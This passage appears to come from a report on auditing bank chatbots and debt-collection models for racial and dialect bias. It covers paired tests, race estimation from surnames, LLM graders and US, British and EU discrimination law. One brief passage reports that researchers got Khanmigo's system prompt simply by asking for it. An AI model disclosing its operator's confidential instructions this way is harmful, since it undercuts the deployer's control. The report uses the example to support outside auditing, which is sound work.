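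The categories overlap, which would be a problem in an audit. "Statement of facts" also covers possible legal consequences, so one coder might put a warning to Washington in that category while another puts the same warning to Walsh under "legal deterrent". The list also has no category for withholding an option, perhaps because the researchers built it from what collectors said.

### What makes debtors pay

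The best evidence on actual effects comes from calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied these calls in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Having humans take over six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers first called by AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and were more likely to miss later payments.

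Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI was worse at getting promises that felt binding. If so, requests for promises are among the tactics most worth coding, even though they can be polite. But this explanation is tentative, and newer models may be more persuasive.

A model may also put different pressure on two customers with the same debt because of how upset they seem. *EmoDebt* (2025) warns that a model may escalate the tension when a debtor gets angry and concede unfairly when a debtor sounds desperate.

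A tactic that gets debtors to pay isn't necessarily acceptable. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains models to negotiate debts using different emotional tones, and its scoring guide marks down threats the debtor recognises as empty and overly empathetic language. A guide like this measures how well the model serves the creditor, so an auditor shouldn't use it to measure fairness.

Most other studies use simulated debtors. Yang and colleagues created 1,000 test debtors with different finances, personalities and levels of legal knowledge, and had a language model play them. Various models then acted as collectors and tried to agree on repayment plans with them.

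| Simulated debtor's behaviour | Reached an agreement | Agreed plans the debtor's income could sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 86.1% | 99.6% |
| Helpless | 80.4% | 90.7% |
| Avoidant | 65.1% | 95.6% |
| Confrontational | 52.8% | 97.4% |

Helpless debtors agreed to a plan far more often than confrontational ones, but about 9% of their plans were unsustainable, compared with under 3% for confrontational debtors. The helpless debtors may have had less money to begin with, or they may have accepted terms that others would have resisted. Counting every agreement as a success would hide this difference, so an audit should also record whether the customer can afford the plan.

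A repayment plan can have harsh terms even when its wording is gentle. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models generally conceded more than two finance professionals did, negotiating recovery of 87% to 96% of the debt compared with the professionals' 98.5%. GPT-4o came close to the professionals on repayment speed, but its plans left simulated debtors in worse financial health than the professionals' plans did. The amount due immediately and the time allowed for repayment are therefore useful measures of pressure, alongside the wording.

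### The missing test of debtor identity

No study seems to have tested a debt-collection model on the same debt and conversation while changing only the debtor's race, gender or dialect. Yang and colleagues came close by including the debtor's name, age and gender in the collectors' prompt, but they compared results only by behaviour. Their debtors also differed in income, debt and personality, so splitting the existing results by gender wouldn't isolate its effect.

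Persuasive pressure may differ between groups if a model adjusts it to how customers seem to feel or behave. *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) describes a collector that adapts to the debtor's emotions and recent behaviour, supporting cooperative debtors and confronting those who threaten, manipulate or consistently avoid the issue. If such a model misread a message in AAVE as hostile, it would press that customer harder even if it never inferred the customer's race. Models often label a tweet's sentiment differently in AAVE and standard English, as noted earlier, so this error is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens in debt collection.

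A bank could test for this by adapting that study's simulated debtors. The collectors had to name their tactic at every turn, so a tester could change only the debtor's name or dialect and compare how often the model chose "legal deterrent". The tester would still need to check those labels against the messages, since a model might mislabel a threat as a statement of facts.

Full conversations alone also make poor paired tests because the simulated debtor reacts to what the collector writes. If the first message to Washington is slightly colder, she may reply more sharply and get a warning two turns later. The tester should first give the model identical conversation histories and compare only its next message, then run full conversations to see whether small differences grow.

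## Auditing messages already sent to real customers

Testing a late-fee model before launch shows a bank how one version of the model answered one set of messages. Six months later, staff may have edited the system prompt, the vendor may have replaced the model, and customers will have raised problems the testers never thought of. Real conversations also run over several turns. If a customer named Washington gets a cool first reply and gives up, while one named Walsh asks again and gets her $35 back, a test of first replies would miss most of the difference between them.

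The bank can look for such differences in the messages it has already sent. This kind of observational audit covers real customers, with their own wording and problems. But it lacks the main advantage of a paired test, because Walsh and Washington now have different cases.

### From the message log to a fair comparison

The auditor first chooses a set of comparable cases, such as every request in the past six months to waive a late fee. Each conversation should count once, however many messages it contains. Abandoned requests should stay in the set, since removing them would exclude customers who gave up because of the model's replies.

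Next, someone who cannot see the customer's name should code the outcomes, such as the amount credited, any conditions or warnings, and how many times the customer had to ask. The auditor then adjusts for facts that can legitimately affect a waiver, such as earlier late fees or a bank error, and compares the groups.

Without that adjustment, the comparison can be badly wrong in either direction. The table shows waivers at two invented banks.

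| | First late fee | Repeat late fee | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, white customers | 640 of 800 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |
| Bank A, Black customers | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Bank B, white customers | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Bank B, Black customers | 480 of 800 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

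Bank A's model treats the two groups alike for each kind of fee. The 18-point gap arises because a larger share of the white customers' requests concern a first late fee. This doesn't settle whether the bank can justify being so strict about repeat fees. Bank B's model is harsher to Black customers on both kinds of fee, but the overall rates are equal because a larger share of Black customers' requests concern a first fee.

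The auditor can adjust Bank B's figures by weighting the gap for each type of fee by that type's share of all requests. First late fees make up 1,300 of the 2,000 requests, or 65%, so the adjusted gap is 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 10 = 16.5 points.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes how an adjustment can fail when the analyst leaves out a fact that affected the decision and differs between groups, such as payment history. The analyst may then mistake the effect of that fact for discrimination. This is less of a problem with a language model than with a loan officer, because the bank can save everything the model received.

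The opposite mistake is to adjust for something that stands in for the protected characteristic. Suppose a model waives the fee for 80% of requests in standard English and 50% of requests in AAVE, and 10% of white customers and 40% of Black customers write in AAVE. White customers then get a waiver 77% of the time and Black customers 68% of the time. If the auditor adjusts for dialect, the nine-point gap disappears, even though the model's reaction to dialect caused all of it. Jung and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ayres about the *Griggs* case, that adjusting for high school diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap at the power company even though the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute.

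The customer's message also contains facts that should affect the reply, such as a stay in hospital. The auditor can record those facts separately and adjust for them, without adjusting for dialect, spelling or politeness.

Jung and colleagues propose a more formal solution for decisions with a measurable aim. The analyst first uses all the available data, including race, to estimate how well a favourable decision would serve that aim. In lending, the estimate could be the applicant's chance of repaying. The analyst then compares decisions for people with similar estimates, without adjusting for anything else, so a variable that stands in for race affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts repayment. Finally, the analyst tests how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

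They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. These disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that adjusted for everything on record.

The method works less well for late fees. A bank might waive a fee to keep a reliable customer, and then future payments are a reasonable measure. But it might also waive a fee it charged by mistake, and a customer with a poor payment record deserves that refund too.

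Comparing how reliably the two groups paid after getting waivers can mislead, as Jung and colleagues explain. Suppose white loan applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank lends to everyone whose chance is at least 90%. Black borrowers will repay more often, as if the bank had held them to a higher standard, even though it applied the same standard to everyone.

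### Estimating race from a surname and an address

All of these comparisons require the bank to know which group each customer belongs to, and often it doesn't. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that some laws, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbid organisations to collect data on race while requiring them to treat racial groups fairly. Where the law allows a company to ask, customers who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

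Many analysts therefore estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census data on the racial makeup of an area with census data on how common a surname is in each racial group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula in its simplest form:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

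The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for each group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for Lakisha Washington, with invented figures.

| Group | Share of her area | People named Washington per 100,000 in the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 400 | 40 | 40 / 50 = 80% |
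| White | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 / 50 = 8% |
| Other | 10% | 60 | 6 | 6 / 50 = 12% |

Without the surname, the estimate would have been 10%. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. A variant of the method also uses first names, which would probably raise the estimate for someone named Lakisha.

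BISG is still in use. California doesn't record voters' race when they register, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, estimates it using a version of BISG with larger name dictionaries.

The estimates are generally accurate on average but have several known weaknesses. The census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer surnames. A bank's customers may also differ from the population of their area. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, but McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, because the census category "Asian" combines groups with different surnames and different places of settlement. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and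 geolocation* (2023) reduces such errors by adding voter files that record which surnames occur where.

### How estimated race can hide a gap

Even accurate probabilities can produce a badly wrong estimate of a gap. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of customers with two surnames in one area. Those with the first surname have an 80% probability of being Black and those with the second have a 20% probability, and everyone else is white. The model waives the fee for 60% of white customers and 50% of Black customers, so the true gap is ten points. The bank can observe only the rates by surname:

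First surname: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%

Second surname: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60% = 58%

The usual method weights each customer by the estimated probability of belonging to a group. This gives 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 58% = 53.2% for Black customers and 0.2 × 52% + 0.8 × 58% = 56.8% for white customers. The estimated gap is 3.6 points, about a third of the true one, because each group's average includes many customers from the other group.

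McCartan and colleagues observed the same problem in North Carolina, where voters do report their race. The gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting by BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points. Some analysts instead assign each person to a single group, for example by counting someone with a 61% probability of being Black as Black. This can bias the result in either direction.

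Their own method, BIRDiE, works backwards from the rates by surname. In the example above, the two equations have only one solution, 50% for Black customers and 60% for white customers, which recovers the true gap. The calculation is more complicated with many surnames and areas but follows the same principle. In North Carolina, BIRDiE estimated the gap at 48.5 points.

The appropriate method depends on how the model discriminates. Simple weighting is accurate only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. A model that reacts to dialect would violate this assumption. BIRDiE instead assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, which would be false if the model reacted to the name "Washington". A bank that keeps surnames out of the prompt therefore has a better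 case for using BIRDiE.

Whichever method it uses, the bank should report a wider margin of error than it would with recorded race. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) notes that many studies treat the estimated probabilities as certain, which makes their confidence intervals misleading.

Estimating customers' race also raises privacy concerns, because the bank is creating sensitive information that customers never gave it, and some of that information is wrong. The bank should keep the estimates out of customer records so that the model never receives them, and it should report only group totals.

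### Replaying cases and repeating the audit

An adjusted gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the identity cue caused the difference. To test that, the auditor can replay the cases behind the gap, much as OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with different names. The auditor gives the model the saved conversation up to the reply in question, keeps the original system prompt and model version, and changes only the name.

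The auditor also has to replay each case under the original name. Suppose a model waives half of all fees at random, and the auditor picks 100 cases in which it refused a Black customer. If the auditor replays them with white-sounding names, about 50 will end in a waiver. But about 50 would also end in a waiver under the original names, because the auditor selected only refusals. Without the original-name replay, the auditor could mistake the first result for strong evidence of bias.

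If changing the name makes no difference, the customers' wording may still explain the gap. The auditor can test this by replaying the cases with the dialect rewritten. A replay can't show how the customer would have responded to a different answer, so it is most reliable for one reply at a time.

The bank should repeat both kinds of test. Rerunning a fixed set of paired cases after every change to the model or prompt can catch a problem before customers encounter it. Regularly comparing real messages can catch problems in cases the fixed set doesn't cover, such as a new type of complaint. The bank also needs to record which model and prompt version produced each saved message, or it won't be able to tell when a gap began.

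Monthly checks add up to many comparisons, so the bank has to correct for false alarms. Small samples also delay detection. A bank with 100 late-fee requests a month from each group would need about four months of data to detect the ten-point gap in the earlier example, and longer if it had to estimate customers' race.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers, journalists and customers can't see a company's message log, but they can send messages to its chatbot. Harvey and colleagues designed the method behind their Rufus audit for people with only this kind of access. They used Amazon's own sample questions, which also helps outsiders because a company can hardly object to a test of the questions it recommends.

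Harvey and colleagues advise building a copy of a chatbot, as they did with Rufus, only if the auditor knows which model the company uses and what its system prompt contains. Some chatbots will give out their system prompt when asked. In October 2024, the researchers got what looked like the prompt for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, this way. A copy may still lack other parts of the system. Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, for example, so arithmetic errors in a copy without one would not be evidence that the real product makes them.

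Outsiders face a bigger obstacle with a bank than with Amazon. Anyone with an Amazon account can ask Rufus about a jacket, but only a customer who has been charged a late fee can ask a bank to waive it. Customers could share their conversations with a researcher, although volunteers may have had worse experiences than most. Outsiders can publish what they find, but Harvey and colleagues concede that the company has no obligation to respond.

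### When a model grades the conversation

Contact centres routinely grade their staff's conversations with customers, and many now use language models for this. Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls, while a model can check all of them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports a test of 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had resolved the customer's issue. The researchers, who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, then changed one detail at a time and counted how often the answer flipped.

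| Detail changed | Answers that flipped, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Agent's ethnicity, by name only | 6.02% |
| Agent's ethnicity, by name and phrases | 9.71% |
| Agent's gender | 6.78% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.00% |
| Notes from past coaching | 16.44% |
| Customer's profile, such as "VIP Platinum" or "Standard" | 9.64% |

The models also gave inconsistent answers when the transcript had not changed. Claude Sonnet 4, the most consistent model across all the changes, flipped 5.41% of its answers on changed transcripts and 1.33% on identical ones. DeepSeek-R1 flipped about 10.9% on changed transcripts and 9.0% on identical ones, so most of its flips could be random.

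The flip rates don't record which way the answers changed, so they don't show that any group of agents got worse grades. The results for phrases are also hard to interpret, because new wording can flip an answer by itself. For example, one rewritten transcript added "howdy folks" and "Ope" to suggest that an agent was white. A separate model rejected 16% of the rewrites with ethnic phrases for changing the meaning, but even those that passed had new wording.

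The most relevant result for customers is in the last row of the table, where the grade for the same conversation sometimes depended on how valuable the customer was. If a bank uses such grades to set bonuses or choose between two versions of its chatbot, it could reward treating customers differently. The study didn't test this, and it never varied the customer's race or gender. Some grading questions could have a similar effect even with an unbiased grader. One is whether the agent matched the customer's tone, which could encourage curt replies to curt customers, although staying calm and professional is also acceptable under the scoring notes.

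Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to ignore identity, customer status and style. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven and rose slightly in the eighth. A bank that uses a model to label outcomes for its own audit would do better to remove names and customer profiles from the transcripts before giving them to the model.

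## Which differences the law counts

Suppose a tester has shown that the bank's model waives the late fee less often for a customer named Washington than for one named Walsh. Whether the bank broke the law still depends on whether a law protects this customer in this kind of transaction, whether her identity caused the difference, whether the difference is serious enough to count, and whether the bank can justify it. Courts have decided few cases about text written by a language model, so most of the answers come from applying older law.

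### Credit customers in the United States

The main federal law for the late-fee case is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which prohibits lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the version that applies to most lenders, and the Federal Reserve has a parallel version.

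The law protects Walsh and Washington even though they aren't applying for anything. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines an "applicant" to include anyone who has already received credit, and a "credit transaction" to include the handling of existing accounts and the collection of debts. It defines discrimination as treating one applicant less favourably than others.

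ECOA's protected characteristics are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The law also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have in good faith used their rights under federal consumer credit law. Those rights include disputing a billing error, so a model that became harsher towards customers who dispute charges could break the law without reacting to anyone's race or sex. Wealth isn't a protected characteristic, so an agent that recommends more expensive products to richer customers doesn't violate ECOA for that reason alone.

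The CFPB's official commentary gives examples of unlawful treatment. A lender may not give men fuller information than women in a similar position, demand more documents from a minority applicant, or relax its credit standards only for a nonminority one. These examples closely match the outcomes an auditor would code in a customer message. The commentary also applies the general rule to account administration and late accounts, so the rule covers a reply about a late fee.

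### Was the name the cause?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court described a simple test of causation, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A paired test does this. An outcome can have several causes of this kind, so the bank can't avoid liability by showing that Washington's payment history also mattered.

The test is harder to apply to one customer when the model's replies vary at random. In the earlier example, the model waives the whole fee in 60% of requests with names like Walsh's and 50% of those with names like Washington's. Of 100 customers in Washington's group, 50 don't get the full waiver. If having a name like Washington's never helps anyone, 10 of those 50 would have got the waiver under a white-sounding name, and the other 40 still wouldn't have. The chance that any one of the 50 missed out because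 of her name is then 20%. That falls short of what an American civil plaintiff generally has to show, which is that her claim is more likely true than not.

A regulator or a group of customers can avoid this problem by proving a pattern. Washington could also argue that having a worse chance than Walsh injured her, whatever the result. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1993 from contractors in Jacksonville, Florida, who challenged a programme that reserved some city contracts for minority-owned businesses. But that case was about the right to sue a government, and might not help a customer who wants damages from a bank.

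### Is a name or a dialect the same as race?

A court would probably treat a consistent penalty for distinctively Black names as race discrimination, even if the bank argued that its model reacted to a name, which people of any race can have. That argument failed in *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005), where a chief executive insisted on calling an employee named Mamdouh "Manny" because he thought a Western name would be better for business. A federal appeals court upheld a finding of race discrimination and observed that names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity.

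The bank would have a better argument if it could show that the model responded to the social class a name suggests. Even then, a model that treats Washington as poor because her name suggests she is Black is applying a racial stereotype. Testing names matched for perceived income would help separate the effects of race and class, although a plaintiff shouldn't need to rule out every other association a name has.

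It is harder to say whether the law covers differences in treatment based on dialect. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a company withdrew a Black woman's job offer because she would not cut off her dreadlocks. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that the law protects traits a person can't change but not cultural practices associated with race. A bank could make the same argument about AAVE, particularly if its model treats white customers who write that way just as badly. The results for OLMo would give such a bank some support, because the model's responses changed when the user wrote in AAVE even though it never identified the user as Black.

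Customers whose English suggests a foreign origin may be better protected. Federal employment guidelines have long counted treatment based on a national group's linguistic characteristics as national origin discrimination. A speaker of Nigerian Pidgin could therefore have a stronger claim than a speaker of AAVE, even if the model treated both the same.

### Whose intent matters?

American courts usually decide disparate treatment cases by asking why the decision-maker acted. A bank could argue that its staff never considered race and that a model has no motives.

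Under the CFPB's commentary, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". The Bureau presumably had human staff in mind, but the sentence concerns how the lender treated the customer, and the bank is the lender whatever it uses to write its messages.

A major revision of Regulation B in April 2026, described in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), kept that sentence but added a comment elsewhere that points toward the opposite conclusion. The comment permits criteria that are neutral on their face unless they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

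The two comments could produce different results for names and dialects. A first name is not a business criterion for any bank, so a penalty for Black names looks like unequal treatment, whether or not it is conscious. A preference for formal English looks more like a neutral criterion, which is lawful under the new comment unless someone at the bank intended it as a proxy. This reading is plausible but untested. Courts don't have to follow either comment, and the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, interprets the revised rule as requiring proof of intentional discrimination.

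In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly benefited men. It held that a legislature that knows a neutral rule will hurt women doesn't necessarily intend to hurt them. A court would probably be less forgiving of a bank that keeps using a model after an audit shows it is harsher to customers with Black names, because the bank is knowingly continuing unequal treatment.

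Whether a discrimination claim can proceed can depend on whether it alleges intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an early case about hiring software, a job applicant sued the company whose software had screened his applications. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. Credit customers may no longer be able to bring disparate impact claims.

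### How small a difference can count?

Regulation B sets no minimum size for a difference in treatment, so Washington's credit, which was $15 smaller than Walsh's, counts as less favourable treatment. The Supreme Court took a similar view of employment law in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), where it held that a worker challenging a transfer must show some harm, but the harm need not be significant.

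It is less certain that a difference in tone counts. Federal courts hear only cases about concrete injuries, and a correct but cool reply may not qualify as one, though it could still be useful evidence. If the model is also slower to offer Black customers a payment plan, a consistent difference in warmth makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Washington also doesn't seem to have a right to an explanation for the refused waiver. Lenders must give reasons for an "adverse action", but the regulation's definition excludes actions taken because an account is late. The bank can therefore lawfully give her no reason, as long as it doesn't give better reasons to similar customers of another race.

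A bank can defend unequal treatment by giving a legitimate reason for it, such as two earlier late fees, unless the reason turns out to be a pretext. Random variation can easily explain one odd pair of replies, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that persists over thousands of pairs. Discrimination law offers little protection against treatment that is merely arbitrary, so a bank that decided every waiver by tossing a coin would be treating customers badly but not discriminating.

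### What changed in April 2026

Before the revision, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact. A lender whose neutral practice had such an impact could defend it only by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A bank whose model favoured customers who wrote in formal English would have had trouble passing this test, since grammar has little to do with whether someone deserves a waiver, and the bank might have been able to reduce the gap by fixing the credit amount in the prompt.

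The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that this "effects test" doesn't apply under ECOA. The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the change. Some warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The Bureau replied that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and hinder the use of models that expand access to credit, and that the choice belonged to Congress in any case.

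The legal dispute is about the wording of the statutes. The Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and federal law on age discrimination at work prohibits actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. Both phrases refer to effects. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics, and the CFPB reads that phrase as referring only to the reason for an action.

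Opponents point out that a 1976 Senate report on the law said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and follow *Griggs*. They also cite the 2015 case *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including its section on lending, which has no wording about effects either. The CFPB responds that this section sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if disparate impact claims didn't exist, while ECOA has no such exemption. This is a reasonable distinction, but it relies heavily on one exemption, which the Bureau concedes Congress added well after passing the original section.

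Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, because they stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes in 2024. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims under ECOA, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two have assumed without deciding that the claims exist. No appeals court has definitively ruled them out, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

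Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The rule also narrowed the ban on "discouragement". Lenders previously could not make statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. Now a statement breaks the ban only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. An unfriendly reply about a late fee would rarely do that, but it is still unlawful to tell a customer not to bother applying after he mentions that he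 is retired.

One of the new examples of permitted statements is encouragement to seek out resources on financial literacy. In the original late-fee example, the model sent Washington a link to a page on budgeting but gave Walsh a later due date. The link is clearly not discouragement under the new rule, but offering later due dates only to white customers would still be unequal treatment under the general rule against discrimination.

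### What the rule means for audits

Some lenders asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone can't prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts, so a court might accept a well-designed paired test as evidence against a bank.

Lenders also asked for confirmation that they may still estimate customers' race to check their own compliance. The Bureau decided only that the subject was too detailed for a regulation, so Husch Blackwell is being generous when it describes the Bureau as signalling that they can. But the firm also recommends that lenders keep monitoring because other laws still allow disparate impact claims, and that advice is sound.

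Under Regulation B, the results of a lender's qualifying self-test are privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation, so regulators and customers generally can't use them as evidence. To qualify, the test has to create information that the lender couldn't get from its existing files. A paired test with invented customers seems to meet that requirement, while an analysis of old messages probably doesn't. A bank might therefore be more willing to run the paired test, although it needs both.

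### Housing, contracts and public accommodations

If the late payment were on a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act would also apply. It covers home loans, home equity credit and rentals, and it protects families with children and people with disabilities, but it doesn't cover age or marital status. It also prohibits statements about a sale or rental that indicate a preference based on a protected characteristic, so the text of a message can itself be a violation. The unequal ZIP code recommendations described earlier would raise the separate problem of steering.

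Disparate impact claims remain available in housing, but under *Inclusive Communities* a statistical gap isn't enough, and the plaintiff has to identify a policy that caused it. For a model, that policy might be an instruction to waive fees "where appropriate". In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), an employment case, the Supreme Court accepted that leaving decisions to supervisors' judgment can be a practice with a disparate impact. A plaintiff could argue that the same applies to leaving decisions to a model's judgment.

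The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wants to remove its own disparate impact rules. It first adopted them in 2013 and, after a court blocked a 2020 revision, reinstated the original version in 2023. In a proposal published on 14 January, HUD (2026) said it would leave disparate impact to the courts. In mid-September, Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard, which suggests that the repeal wasn't complete. Even a final repeal would leave the Supreme Court's decision in place, and HUD says its proposal doesn't change anyone's rights or obligations.

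Another federal law, section 1981, dates from just after the Civil War. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. Congress later clarified that this right includes changing a contract and enjoying its benefits, so the law covers a cardholder who asks for a waiver. It applies to nearly every kind of business, but only to discrimination by race or ethnicity. The plaintiff must prove that the discrimination was intentional. Since a 2020 Supreme Court decision involving Comcast, she must also prove that she would have been treated differently if she had been white.

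Section 1981 offers little protection against rudeness. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), a petrol station clerk insulted a Hispanic customer with racial slurs, but a federal appeals court rejected her claim because she had been able to complete her purchase. A missing "thank you" therefore won't support a claim either. A warning about Washington's credit record is more closely related to the contract itself, especially if it leads her to pay earlier than Walsh.

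Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on public accommodations, protects bank customers even less. It covers hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment, but not banks or most shops. It would apply to a hotel whose chatbot gave fuller restaurant recommendations to white guests than to others. It doesn't prohibit sex discrimination, and customers who sue under it can get a court order but not damages.

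Disability is the exception because the Americans with Disabilities Act, which explicitly covers banks, prohibits some standards and methods that have a discriminatory effect. If a model gave worse answers to messages with many spelling mistakes, a customer with dyslexia might therefore have a claim that a speaker of AAVE would not.

### State law

State laws fill some of the gaps. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, and those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. Some of these statutes allow disparate impact claims, and state courts can interpret them without following the CFPB. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights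 protections in lending and housing.

California's Unruh Act is much broader than federal law on public accommodations. It requires "full and equal" services from businesses of every kind and sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation, which makes even a $15 difference worth suing over. But plaintiffs generally have to prove intentional discrimination, which again raises the question of whose intent matters.

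In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. Under that law, failing to test a model could have been a violation in itself. SB 26-189 replaced that duty in 2026, and a Colorado customer who gets a worse reply now has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law.

### Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 suits customer messages much better. A business breaks the law if, because of a protected characteristic, it gives a customer lower-quality service than it usually gives the public, or serves the customer in a different manner or on different terms. "Manner" plainly includes tone. Courts can also award compensation for injured feelings, so a customer doesn't have to show she lost money.

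The House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that direct discrimination, Britain's version of disparate treatment, doesn't require a conscious motive. Once a customer proves facts that point to discrimination, the business has to show that there was none, which is difficult for a bank that can't explain why its model wrote what it did.

Indirect discrimination corresponds to disparate impact, and a business can defend a practice that causes it only as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to show the reason for the gap. An auditor who finds that customers writing in Jamaican Patois get fewer refunds would likewise not need to explain how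 the model produced the difference.

The Act has gaps too. Social class isn't a protected characteristic, so the Act allows a model to favour people who write like graduates unless this also disadvantages a protected group. The Act has a broad exception for age in financial services, so the small advantage that Priest found for complaints written in an older person's style might be lawful at a British bank, but ECOA protects American borrowers from some unequal treatment by age.

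### The European Union

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in services based on racial or ethnic origin and sex. For religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, protection mostly depends on national law.

The leading case on proxies is *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up on pylons, where residents couldn't read them, while meters in other districts were at about eye level. The company said it did this because of tampering. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that she could claim discrimination because the measure disadvantaged her too. The court said the policy would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, a question it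 left to the Bulgarian judges.

Under the ruling, a white customer could have a claim if a model treated her worse because it associated her name or dialect with a minority. The court also rejected a Bulgarian requirement that the disadvantage be especially serious, and it considered how offensive and stigmatising the high meters were. A condescending reply could therefore count even if the customer got her money.

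But EU law doesn't treat every proxy for ethnicity as ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a borrower born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court found no discrimination by ethnic origin because country of birth doesn't establish ethnicity. A model that demanded more documents from customers with foreign-sounding names would be harder to defend, since a name is a more direct sign of ethnicity than a birthplace. A court could rule either way on a model that reacted to non-native grammar.

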